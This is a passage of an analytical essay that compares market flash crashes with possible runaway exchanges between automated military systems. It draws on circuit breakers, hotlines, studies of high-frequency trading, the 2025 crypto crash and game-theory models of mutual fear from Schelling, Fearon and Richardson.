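Brown, Gould and Hamilton, who include an army officer and a former bond trader, build on this distinction in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*. They point out that the New York Stock Exchange, not individual traders, triggers its circuit breaker. Combat has no such central control, so they consider an ordinary circuit breaker impractical there.

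A one-sided pause works differently between armed forces than in a market. If one of two systems stops responding altogether, the loop gain falls to zero, and an exchange made up entirely of automatic reactions would end without outside help. But the side that pauses cannot be sure that the exchange is purely automatic. If the enemy means to attack, pausing lets it attack unopposed. An arbiter would be useful mostly because it could assure each side that the other had stopped too.

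The Defense One essay of 2015 recommended a "human circuit breaker", meaning a person in the decision-making process who could shut down an automated system. Brown, Gould and Hamilton argue that unless all sides can halt, human involvement may only delay escalation and could make matters worse. They cite the investors who sold during the flash crash and deepened the fall. They seem right about the risk but too dismissive of delay. If human approval lengthens each round from one second to ten minutes, an exchange that would have taken a minute takes ten hours, which gives governments time to talk to each other.

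### Agreements between opponents

Enemies have built some substitutes for an arbiter. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed one another, and some collided. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, both navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships, and to give notice of dangerous exercises. Officers from the two navies also met every year to go over complaints.

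The agreement has a good record. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, well over 100 American and Soviet warships shadowed each other in the Mediterranean without firing a shot. In 1985 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were much less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. It is hard to know how much the agreement contributed, since relations between the two governments had also changed. The agreement also did not prevent deliberate contact. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships that had entered waters claimed by the Soviet Union in the Black Sea, though neither side opened fire.

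Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the area were going to the ship's aid, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flights for an intervention in the war.

Scharre doubts that the hotline would have helped in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm a malfunction and reported it as one. The Soviets could have called the Pentagon to ask. But an American government that had launched missiles would not have admitted it, so Moscow would have learned almost nothing from a denial.

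Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{denial})}{P(\text{no attack} \mid \text{denial})} = \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{no attack})} \times \frac{P(\text{denial} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{denial} \mid \text{no attack})}$$

If the Americans would issue a denial either way, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. As Scharre recounts on 80,000 Hours, Petrov got better evidence by calling the operators of early-warning radars, who saw nothing. Suppose the radars had a 5% chance of showing nothing during a real attack and a 95% chance during a false alarm. Someone who began with even odds would then put the chance of an attack at 5%.

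A hotline is therefore most useful when it carries a claim that the other side can check, or when both sides already want to believe it. Soviet forces could check Johnson's message by watching where the aircraft went. Automation may make such claims harder to offer, because an officer who can't predict what a system will do next can't honestly reassure the other side about it. Roff warns, in ASU Now's *Are we entering an age of killer robots?*, that autonomous weapons will make it difficult for states to signal their intentions and build confidence.

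From 2015, American and Russian aircraft flew over Syria in support of different sides, and officers used a more local channel, a telephone line, to keep them apart. In April 2017, the Americans used it to warn the Russians before firing cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. Moscow said it was suspending the arrangement, but contacts soon resumed.

The line faced a harder test in February 2018, when several hundred pro-government fighters attacked a post in eastern Syria where American troops were stationed. American officers called their Russian counterparts, who said the attackers weren't theirs. American aircraft and artillery then killed many of the fighters, including Russian mercenaries. The line didn't prevent the battle, but it helped keep the fighting from spreading to regular American and Russian forces on opposing sides.

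All these channels work only as fast as people can talk. With a loop gain of 1.1 and one round a second, an exchange would grow about 300-fold in the minute it might take to place a call. If each round took 40 minutes, as with Tousley's long-range missiles, the officers could talk before the first round was over. The record of hotlines is encouraging for slow exchanges but provides very little evidence about fast ones.

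Some analysts have proposed an autonomous incidents agreement, which would extend the 1972 rules to uncrewed ships and aircraft. No rival powers are known to have signed one, so the idea is untested. Altmann and Sauer thought states were unlikely to agree to limit interactions between autonomous weapons, because they would lose too much military capability. That objection is strong against a ban on opposing swarms but weaker against rules of conduct such as minimum distances, which take away no weapons and which each side can check by watching the other. Greater distance would also give both sides' systems more time to tell an attack from a sudden turn.

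The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents in September 2026. It is too new to know how well it works, and there is no public record yet of either government using it in an emergency. An exchange can halt trading without anyone's consent, but this channel only works if both governments respond. Earlier experience gives some reason to doubt that they will. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

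### A circuit breaker by treaty

Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose a substitute that would work without a phone call. Governments would agree on an "escalation metric", based on factors such as growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require every military AI system to contain a circuit breaker tied to this metric. If the fighting escalated too quickly, the breakers on all sides would pause or scale back offensive action. Surveillance would continue so commanders could see what was happening.

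The proposal addresses the problem of stopping first, because everyone would stop together. But it needs both sides to have the same number. Traders all see the same fall in a public share index, whereas each armed force would have to calculate the escalation metric from its own sensors, some of which the enemy would be trying to deceive. If the limit were 100 and one side's systems calculated 101 while the other's calculated 85, only one side would stop.

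Brown, Gould and Hamilton admit that their breaker could favour an aggressor that achieves its aims without setting it off. Market halts have a similar gap. An index that fell 6% a day for ten days would lose about 46% of its value without tripping the 7% halt. This gap does little to weaken the case for market halts, which are meant to interrupt sudden falls. In war, an invader could plan its advance to stay below the limit and keep whatever it took. It might also seize a town and then trip the breaker on purpose to delay the counterattack.

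They answer by proposing measures that detect subtler aggression and by letting defenders respond in proportion. They also accept that defenders might suffer some short-term defeats if that keeps a skirmish from becoming a larger war. The exception for defenders is the weakest part of this answer. Both sides usually claim to be defending themselves, and two automated systems that each classed the other as the aggressor would keep firing under the exception. The treaty would then need rules, set in advance and written into software, for deciding who had attacked whom.

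Inspection would be difficult too. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Brown, Gould and Hamilton cite as a precedent, can look for physical stocks and equipment, but Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous weapon may look just like a remotely controlled one. They add that no state would open its weapons software to inspection, and that a state that did could change the software back within minutes. A circuit breaker would have the same problem, because each government would have to trust that the enemy's was still switched on.

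Altmann and Sauer suggest checking afterwards instead. They prefer a treaty that bans autonomous weapons and requires human control. Under it, each weapon would carry a secure recorder, which they call a "glass box", to store the data passing between the weapon and its operators. An international body that suspected a violation could ask for the encrypted records. The recorders could not interrupt an exchange in progress, but if the government concerned agreed to hand over the data, they could give investigators something like the trading records that regulators used to reconstruct the flash crash.

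## Whether traders and exchanges share an interest in stability

The argument that enmity makes automated systems less stable depends on traders and exchanges sharing an interest in stability that opposing armed forces lack. Traders and exchanges do share one in the long run, because exchanges earn fees only when people trade, and trading firms earn nothing in a market that investors have permanently left. But a crash takes minutes, and a firm that wants the market to survive may still want to stay out of it until the crash is over.

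Suppose that a crash would drive investors away and cost ten equal trading firms a combined $100 million in future business. If all ten keep buying, they prevent the crash at an expected cost of $30 million, which leaves them $70 million better off as a group. But each firm would pay $3 million to keep buying and would lower the chance of a crash by only 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 10% of the firm's own $10 million share of the loss, or $1 million. Each firm therefore does better if it stops buying, whatever the others do.

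More generally, with $n$ equal firms, a total loss $L$ and a total cost $C$, staying pays for a single firm only if

$$\frac{1}{n} \times \frac{L}{n} > \frac{C}{n}, \quad \text{or} \quad n < \frac{L}{C}$$

In this example L/C is about 3.3, so three large firms would stay but four would not. The figures are invented and real firms differ in size, but the calculation shows how a real shared interest in stability can have little effect on what anyone does in a crash.

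### Who kept buying in May 2010

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, provides the best evidence on how firms behaved in the 2010 crash. They had trading records for more than 15,000 accounts in the E-Mini from 3 to 6 May. They used the three days before the crash to identify intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold throughout the day while holding very little. They classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the others, 189 on an average day, as market makers. Because these groups were based on earlier trading, a firm that changed its behaviour on 6 May stayed in its group, and comparing that day with the previous three could reveal the change.

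The high-frequency traders' share of trading volume fell from 34% on the three ordinary days to 29% on 6 May, and the market makers' share fell from 10% to 9%, so neither group withdrew in large numbers. The bigger problem was how little risk these firms would take even on ordinary days. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500, while the mutual fund's order was for 75,000.

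The high-frequency traders made things worse without panicking. Kirilenko and colleagues compared these traders' holdings with the price second by second and found that the relationship did not change significantly while the price was falling. The firms bought a little, sold it soon afterwards and kept their holdings near zero, as they always did. The market makers' trading pattern did change, but they kept the contracts they had bought until after the five-second pause.

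In the minutes before the low, investors reducing their holdings sold roughly 30,000 more contracts than investors adding to theirs bought. Traders whom Kirilenko and colleagues call opportunistic bought most of the excess. Many of them were probably buying cheap futures and selling the underlying shares to profit from the gap between the two prices. Their buying supported the E-Mini, but their selling moved the pressure to the share market.

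The E-Mini had no market makers required to keep quoting, so the episode was close to a test of what traders will do voluntarily. The intermediaries' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, or 8% of the large sell order. The traders who absorbed most of the selling appear to have done so for profit.

### One share or many

In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) asked whether fast traders generally keep supplying liquidity under stress. The details are in the accepted text, which Sokolov, a co-author, reprinted as a chapter of *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017). The researchers used Nasdaq records for 2008 and 2009 that identified trades by 26 high-frequency firms. For the 40 largest companies in the data, they divided the trading day into ten-second intervals and selected the most extreme 0.1% of price moves,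 which gave them 45,200 jumps averaging about half a per cent.

On average, the fast firms traded against a price jump by a net 243 shares, buying when the price fell and selling when it rose. But the direction of their trading depended on how many stocks jumped in the same ten seconds. When only one jumped, they traded against the move by 1,296 shares. When two or more jumped, they added to each move by an average of 549 shares. They were roughly neutral when exactly two jumped and added to the move when three or more did.

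The size of the jump doesn't explain this, since the firms supplied more liquidity in the largest quarter of jumps than in the smallest. Sokolov and his co-authors think risk limits are the likelier cause. When ten stocks jumped together, the fast firms accumulated more than six times as many shares in total as when one did. A rough measure of how much they could lose in the next ten seconds rose from $936 when one stock jumped to over $5,000 when more than ten did. The firms then reduced their supply of liquidity more than their demand for it.

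A risk limit of this kind is a conservative default that protects the firm using it, but when many firms have similar limits, buyers disappear from all the affected shares at once. A system can therefore be unstable even when each part is cautious, at least where stability depends on someone being willing to act.

The more reassuring half of the result is open to dispute. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied 74 Nasdaq shares and found that in extreme moves lasting 1.5 seconds, fast traders made the crash significantly worse while slower traders steadied the price. Both findings could be right if fast firms push the price at first and trade against the move a few seconds later. Sokolov and his co-authors followed the average jump second by second and found no sign that fast firms added to it on balance, though they could not rule out a push lasting a few milliseconds at the start. The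 finding about joint jumps seems more secure, partly because it fits what happened in May 2010.

### The race for speed

Even on quiet days, trading firms spend a lot of effort taking money from one another. Suppose a firm offers to sell a share at £10.00 and public news makes it worth £10.01. The firm rushes to cancel its offer while others rush to accept it. If another firm accepts before the offer is cancelled, it gains a penny and the seller loses one, so the race is a zero-sum game between the firms.

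Ordinary market data record only the winners of races between traders to act on the same price. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's full message records for 43 trading days in 2015, which include orders and cancellations that arrived too late. They counted an average of 537 races a day in each share of the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

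The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the prizes add up to around $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from British data, and it is much less certain than the count of races. Firms that quote prices must charge for the risk of losing a race. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would lower this charge and make trading about 17% cheaper for investors.

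A £2 race won't crash a market, but the races make it more expensive to stand ready to buy and sell, and thin markets fall further when a large order arrives. Each firm gains from being faster than its rivals, and the fastest send data between Chicago and New York over microwave links, which heavy rain disrupts. But in another essay in his thesis, Sokolov found that when rain took away their advantage, trading became easier and prices became less volatile.

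Exchanges could end the race by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and matching them all at a single price, instead of processing them one at a time. Arriving a few millionths of a second early would then be worth almost nothing. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, explain that exchanges may not want this change because they would lose income from selling speed. In their model, competition keeps trading fees low, so exchanges make their money from speed instead. A 2019 version of the paper names the products they sell as fast data feeds and co-location, which means renting space for a firm's computers beside the exchange's own.

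Exchanges have a reason to avoid crashes, because they lose customers when crashes happen. But they also earn money from a contest that makes quoting more expensive, so their interest in stability has limits.

### Profiting from another trader's ruin

A trader can sometimes gain from a rival's ruin. *Predatory Trading* (2005), by Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen, models this in a market where large traders learn that another large trader has to sell.

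In a simplified version of their model, a share costs $100, and its price falls by $1 for every 1,000 shares that long-term investors have to absorb. A fund in trouble must sell 10,000 shares, at 1,000 a minute. If nobody interferes, the price falls to $90 over ten minutes and the fund gets an average of $95 a share. Suppose instead that a rival holding 5,000 of the same shares sells them alongside the fund during the first five minutes, waits for the fund to finish, then buys them back. The price falls to $85 before it returns to $90.

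The rival has sold at an average of $95 and bought back at $87.50, for a profit of $37,500. The fund gets only $91.25 a share on average, so it loses an extra $37,500. The rival's whole profit comes from the fund, and the price has fallen 50% further than necessary.

In the full model, a trader can also profit by starting the crisis, for example by pushing down a price until a rival can no longer meet its lenders' demands. The lower price may also force other traders to sell. Predators would make a market least liquid when somebody most needs to trade. But Sokolov and his co-authors found that fast traders in a typical jump behaved like ordinary suppliers of liquidity, so predation may be more dangerous when a large trader is visibly in distress.

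Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, was in that position in 1998. Its rivals knew roughly what it held, and many of them sold the same assets. The fund's main creditors shared an interest in preventing a disorderly collapse, but they acted on it only after the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called them together. Fourteen of them then put in about $3.6 billion. One large bank, Bear Stearns, refused to contribute.

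Deception is common enough in markets that there are laws against it. American regulators alleged that Navinder Singh Sarao's false sell orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell orders visible in the E-Mini during parts of 6 May 2010. A court later ordered him to pay penalties and give up profits totaling more than $38 million.

### Attackers who do not want the market to work

Both Sarao and the predator in the model need a working market to keep their profits, but a hostile government might not need one. *The Black Tuesday Attack* (Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a government could crash a stock market by fooling the machine-learning models that investment firms use to forecast prices.

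An attacker would first train its own forecasting model on public data. It would then calculate which small price changes in a few lightly traded shares would make the model predict a steep fall in the whole index, and trade those shares to produce the changes. Other firms' models were probably trained on similar data, so they might make the same mistake. If enough firms sold in response, the index would fall and the forecast would come true. The attack would then be hard to detect, because the models would appear to have been right.

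The attacker would expect to lose money on its trades. Hofweber and colleagues think a state might gladly accept this loss, and laws against manipulation would hardly deter it. But they have only outlined the attack, and admit that its chance of success is hard to estimate. Other traders would keep moving the prices the attacker was trying to set. The plan also needs many firms to act on the same forecast within a short time, which is probably its weakest step.

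The proposed defence brings back the free-rider problem. A firm could train its model on manipulated prices to make it harder to fool, but the model would probably forecast less accurately on ordinary days. The firm alone would bear that loss, but it would share the benefit with every other firm in the market.

There is little evidence of real attacks. The Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems*, a 2026 commentary, states that several Western institutions detected signs of such manipulation in March 2025, but it gives no source and adds that the details are confidential, so the claim is weak evidence. The commentary has better evidence of theft, citing blockchain data showing that hackers linked to North Korea stole over $2 billion in crypto assets in 2025. But thieves need a market to sell what they steal, so North Korea has some interest in keeping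 crypto markets open.

The Atlantic Council commentary also suggests that attackers could make firms doubt their own models and return to slower controls. That would hurt the firms, but it might make a runaway less likely, because each round of trading would take longer.

### The crypto crash of 10 October 2025

Many traders want crypto markets to survive, but there is little common authority over these markets. Trading runs around the clock on many exchanges in different countries, each with its own rules, and nobody can halt it on every exchange.

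On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened China with higher tariffs, and American shares fell 2.7%. After the stock market closed, he announced an additional 100% tariff. Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, fell about 14% from its high that day, and many smaller coins lost more than half their value within minutes.

Much of the selling was automatic. Crypto exchanges let customers bet on prices with a small deposit, and when losses have used up most of the deposit, the exchange's software closes the bet. Closing a bet on rising prices means selling, which lowers the price and uses up other customers' deposits. CoinGlass, a data company, counted more than $19 billion of bets closed this way within 24 hours, the most on record. It thought the true figure was higher, because not every exchange reports all its closures.

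This is a feedback loop whose gain depends on how many other buyers there are. Suppose that every $1 million of forced sales lowers prices enough to force another $0.8 million. The loop gain is 0.8, so the selling eventually dies out, but the total is

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.8} = 5$$

times the original amount. If half of the buyers then leave, each sale might move the price twice as far. The gain becomes 1.6, and the selling grows with every round. The figures are illustrative, but they show how a withdrawal by liquidity providers can turn a loop that only amplifies a shock into a runaway.

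Data companies and traders reported that market makers pulled back, and the exchanges' safeguards gave them a reason to. When a losing customer's deposit and the exchange's reserve fund can't cover the customer's losses, many exchanges close winning bets on the other side, a practice called auto-deleveraging. This protects the exchange from insolvency, but a market maker may be using the winning bet to offset a loss elsewhere, and closing it exposes the firm to further price falls. A firm that expects this may prefer to stop trading early.

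Binance, the largest exchange, let customers use a token called USDe, designed to be worth a dollar, as a deposit. The token's price fell to about 65 cents on Binance while it stayed close to a dollar on some other markets. Binance valued the deposits at its own lower price, so its software closed more bets than it would have at those markets' prices. The exchange later paid about $283 million to customers who had lost money because of this and similar price gaps.

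No trading halt across exchanges stopped the fall. It seems to have ended when the software had closed the most vulnerable bets and buyers came in at the low prices. Bitcoin regained part of its loss within hours, so a market can recover without an arbiter. Binance's payment shows that an exchange will spend money to protect its long-run reputation, but the payment came after the crash and didn't keep anybody trading during it.

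Regulation explains at most part of the gap between a 2.7% fall in shares and a 14% fall in bitcoin. Crypto traders had borrowed more heavily, and the worst news came late on a Friday, when fewer people were trading. Much of the public evidence comes from exchanges and data companies, which have fewer records of who traded than American regulators had in 2010.

### Halts that hasten selling

An exchange's power to halt trading can also make a crash worse. If traders expect a halt, they may hurry to sell before it happens, and their sales bring it closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

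Consider an investor whose share has fallen to $95.50, when trading will stop at $95. She needs to sell today. If trading continues, she expects to get $96 by waiting. If it stops, she expects only $93 when it reopens. With a probability $p$ of a halt, waiting is worth

$$96(1 - p) + 93p = 96 - 3p$$

dollars. This is less than $95.50 once the chance of a halt exceeds one in six. Below that, she waits and the halt does nothing. Above it, she sells at once, which makes a halt more likely and gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell.

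Avanidhar Subrahmanyam proposed a theory of this kind in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). Cho and colleagues tested for the effect in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), using detailed records from Taiwan, where the exchange limited how far a share price could move in a day. Prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they fell faster as they approached the lower limit, which is the one relevant to crashes.

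In China, from the start of January 2016, a 5% fall in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the rule's first trading day, the index fell 5%, and the fall reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, going from 5% to 7% took only a minute or two of trading, and the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said that the rule had produced a magnet effect.

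Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. But the two thresholds were also close together. After the first halt, investors knew that another fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day. American rules leave six points between the first halt and the second, and none of the four halts in March 2020 led to a second one on the same day. China's trouble probably came more from the poor design of its halts than from the idea of halting trading.

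The treaty-based circuit breaker for military systems could have the same effect. If commanders could see the escalation metric approaching its limit, they would have a reason to fire before the pause.

### How much depends on compulsion

A common interest in stability is most effective when one organisation bears most of the cost of a crash and can act alone. CME ran the only market for the E-Mini, so when its own safeguard paused trading for five seconds, traders couldn't take their orders to another exchange. Shares, by contrast, trade on many exchanges. On 6 May 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many shares under its own rules, but other exchanges kept matching orders in them at worse and worse prices.

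After the crash, the exchanges adopted the price bands together. According to a document on the plan published by the SEC, every venue that trades the covered shares must have and enforce written policies for complying with the bands. The exchanges themselves believe that the bands have reduced the harm from sudden price moves. They shared an interest in the rule, but it works because all of them have to follow it.

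Duties on individual traders have a weaker record. In 2010, some market makers in American shares already had to keep quoting prices. Many met the duty by offering to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000, and never expected anyone to accept. When other orders vanished on 6 May, some trades went through at those prices, and the exchanges later cancelled them. From December 2010, the SEC required these firms to keep their quotes within a set distance of the market price, usually 8% for shares in large companies.

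The evidence suggests that ordinary profit-seeking keeps prices steady on most days, including during many sudden moves in single shares. When many prices fall at once, profit-seeking becomes unreliable, and a shared interest in stability does little to replace it unless somebody can make everyone act together. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes. But the lack of a common authority seems a better reason to expect trouble between armed forces than the lack of goodwill, since trading firms show each other little goodwill in a crash.

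Researchers could separate interest from compulsion by comparing how firms with and without quoting duties behaved in the same share during the same seconds, for example before and after the rule of December 2010. If duties matter, firms that had them should have kept their quotes closer to the market price in sudden falls after the rule, while voluntary traders' quotes changed little. If common interest matters more, both groups should have quoted close to the price even before the rule.

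This would require better records than most studies have had. Kirilenko and colleagues could identify accounts but not see orders that never led to a trade, so they could not tell when a firm had withdrawn its quotes. Message records like those from London would show withdrawals to the microsecond. Researchers would also need to know which firms had a duty to quote. Crypto markets offer another comparison, because some firms trade both there and on regulated exchanges. If the same firm kept quoting on a regulated exchange but left an unregulated one after the same news, its general interest in healthy markets could not explain the difference.

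## Whether war is zero-sum, and what opposed interests do to feedback

Most wars are mixed-motive games, in which opponents share some interests even though each counts the other's losses as gains. The kind of flash war that people fear has to be a game of this type. If only the opposed interests mattered, war would be zero-sum and neither side could gain from joint restraint. Trading firms have a more obvious shared interest in keeping their market open.

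### What enemies have in common

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) treats pure conflict as a special case that would arise only in a war of complete extermination. In any other war, there are outcomes that both sides want to avoid. Schelling defines winning as doing well by one's own values, which need not mean doing better than the enemy. He points out that a successful labor strike doesn't bankrupt the employer and may never take place.

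It isn't obvious that a conflict can be non-zero-sum. In his preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had become a defence minister in Britain's Labour government. Strachey told him that he hadn't understood this until he read the book. He knew that enemies could have common interests, but had assumed those interests were separate from the conflict.

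Fearon (1995) reached a similar conclusion in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. If a war destroys lives or resources on both sides, both would have done better to agree on the same final result without fighting, even if the winner gains more than it loses.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each of them 20. Fighting is then worth 50 − 20, or 30, to each side, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 30. Fearon argues that rational governments can miss such a bargain mainly because they have private information about their strength and resolve, with reasons to misrepresent it, and because they often cannot commit to keeping a promise.

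The problem of commitment is clearest when striking first gives an advantage. If whoever strikes first wins the territory 80% of the time, and each side loses 20 by fighting, striking first is worth 80 − 20, or 60, to either side. Satisfying both would take 120, but the territory is worth only 100, so any division leaves at least one side better off striking first. A war would leave them with just 60 between them, so they still have a strong common interest in peace, but neither can make a binding promise not to strike.

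Automation could weaken this common interest by lowering the cost of war. In the example without a first-strike advantage, if machines did most of the fighting and each side's cost fell to 5, the range of acceptable bargains would shrink from 30–70 to 45–55. Both sides would still prefer a bargain in that range to war, but they would be more likely to miss it. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war is partly a matter of chance. If so, the width of the range alone does not determine whether war occurs.

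No outcome of a zero-sum game is bad for both sides, so two governments playing one could never end up in a war that both wished they had avoided. Anyone who fears a flash war as a disaster for both sides therefore accepts that the two sides share an interest in preventing it.

So enmity can reduce the shared interest in avoiding war without removing it altogether. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war, and each government values a loss to the enemy at half as much as an equal gain of its own. Each then counts the war as a net loss of 20 − 10, or 10. The shared interest disappears only when a government would accept any loss to inflict an equal one. Some leaders may feel this way, and Fearon notes that others enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. But most governments at war seem to care more about their own survival than about the enemy's ruin.

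### How a small doubt can make attack the best reply

Two sides that share an interest in peace may still fight. Schelling imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

Schelling modeled this as a game in which two countries each decide whether to launch a surprise attack. The table gives one side's payoffs in a version of that game, and the other side's payoffs mirror them.

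| | The other side waits | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| This side waits | 100 | −90 |
| This side attacks | 90 | 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides. If a government is sure that the other side will wait, it should wait too. If it sees a 5% chance of an attack, waiting is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 90, or 90.5, while attacking is worth 0.95 × 90, or 85.5, so it should still wait. But at a 15% chance, waiting is worth 71.5 and attacking is worth 76.5. A government that wants peace should then attack, even though it thinks the other side will probably do nothing.

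The tipping point in this example is 10%. In general, if peace is worth 1 and a successful surprise attack is worth $v$, attacking pays once the chance of being attacked exceeds

$$1 - v$$

In Schelling's own example, a surprise attack was worth half as much as peace, so a government could tolerate a 50% chance of attack before striking first. The danger depends heavily on how much a surprise attack can achieve. If surprise attacks in the table's game worked only half the time for either side, attacking a side that waits would be worth 45 on average, and the tipping point would rise from 10% to 55%.

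This led Schelling to the odd suggestion that a country might benefit from visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or from paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the two countries to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

Hostility lowers the tipping point. If each side subtracts from its own payoff a fraction $w$ of the other's, the tipping point becomes

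$$1 - v\,\frac{1 + w}{1 - w}$$

Suppose that $w$ is 0.05, so that each side values harm to the enemy at a twentieth of an equal gain to itself. In Schelling's example, the tipping point falls only from 50% to about 45%. In the table's game, it falls from 10% to about 0.5%. A little hostility therefore matters much more between forces that can't survive a surprise attack than between forces that can. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the effect of adversarial intent depends partly on the weapons.

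The problem can also arise without enmity. Schelling noted that the same payoffs describe partners who each fear that the other will run off with the money. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) makes the same comparison with a bank run. Depositors who don't need cash and wish each other no harm can still empty the bank because they fear that others will withdraw their money.

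### Fear that feeds on itself

In Schelling's simple game, each side had a known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or accident. If both probabilities were below the tipping point, both sides chose to wait. If either was above it, both chose to attack. The danger never rose gradually in this model, although Schelling had expected this kind of fear to grow step by step as each side worried about the other's worry.

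He got a spiral only after he added an imperfect warning system. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms, and a false alarm may lead a country to attack by mistake. A worried government usually makes its system more sensitive. This increases the chance that it will attack by mistake, which gives the other government a reason to make its system more sensitive too.

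Schelling showed that the two sides settle down only if their responses to each other multiply to less than 1, the same condition as a loop gain below 1. Suppose that in a crisis each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 1% plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 2%. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead, both settle at 10%. If each adds more than the other's full chance, both chances keep rising instead of settling at a low level.

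Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces this test to Schelling's training as an economist in the 1940s. In the models he learned, people spend more when their incomes rise, and their spending raises other people's incomes. The economy settles if each round of extra spending is smaller than the last. Schelling applied the same mathematics to fear. In his warning model, each side adjusts to what the other is doing now, without deciding to start a war or working out how the other will respond. This describes two automated systems quite well, though it is a crude picture of a government.

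People were already imagining something like a flash war in April 1958, while Schelling was writing *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the first version of this analysis. That month, the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko held a press conference about American bombers. According to Wilson, a news report had claimed that the bombers had taken off several times because radar operators had mistaken birds or meteorites for an attack. Gromyko said that if Soviet bombers took off at the same moment, the two fleets might meet over the Arctic, and each side might conclude that the other had started a war.

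Baliga and Sjöström found that fear can also spread without false alarms. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to buy new weapons. Each knows the expense and political downsides it would face, but not those the other would face.

For example, suppose that each of two governments gains 1 by arming when the other does not, and loses 100 by staying unarmed when the other arms. Each government's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90. A government whose cost is below 1 will arm whatever the other does, but the chance of a cost that low is only about 1%. Governments with higher costs would rather that nobody armed.

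However, a government with a cost of 2 knows that the other might be one of these rare aggressors. If $p$ is the chance that the other side will arm, arming pays when the cost is below

$$(1 - p) \times 1 + p \times 100 = 1 + 99p$$

With $p$ at about 1%, this comes to 2.1, so the government whose cost is 2 also arms. Every government with a cost below 2.1 then arms, which raises $p$ and moves the limit to 3.3, then to 4.6, and so on. After 24 steps the limit passes 90 and every government arms, including those that most dislike arming.

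Fear spreads this way only if there are governments at every level of cost. If none had a cost between 1 and 50, the spread would stop at once, because a government with a cost of 50 would arm only if it saw almost a 50% chance that the other would. Baliga and Sjöström also show that fear can't spread this way if everybody knows one side's costs. So a rare aggressor is dangerous mainly when many other governments are nearly as willing to arm and nobody can tell them apart.

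Talking can help, even though either side may lie. Baliga and Sjöström let the governments exchange messages before deciding whether to arm, and found that if those certain to arm are rare enough, talk can reduce the chance of an arms race from 100% to almost zero. In their solution, moderately hawkish governments admit it, because they care most about making the same choice as the other side. Their honesty leaves a gap in the range of arming costs among those who claim to be peaceful, which stops the fear from spreading. But Baliga and Sjöström add that talk can't solve the problem if its cause is a faulty warning system. Governments can reassure each other about their motives much more easily than about false alarms from their sensors.

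### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, wrote down a simpler model of mutual fear in the first half of the twentieth century. He meant it for arms races, but it can also describe an exchange of attacks. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two sides' levels of attack at a given moment. Richardson's equations for how fast they change are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

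The numbers $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each side reacts to the other, while $a$ and $b$ measure damping, or how quickly each side would scale back if left alone. In Richardson's arms races, damping came from the expense of weapons, while here it could come from rules that make a system slow down or stop. The terms $g$ and $h$ stand for grievances, which drive each side to act regardless of what the other does.

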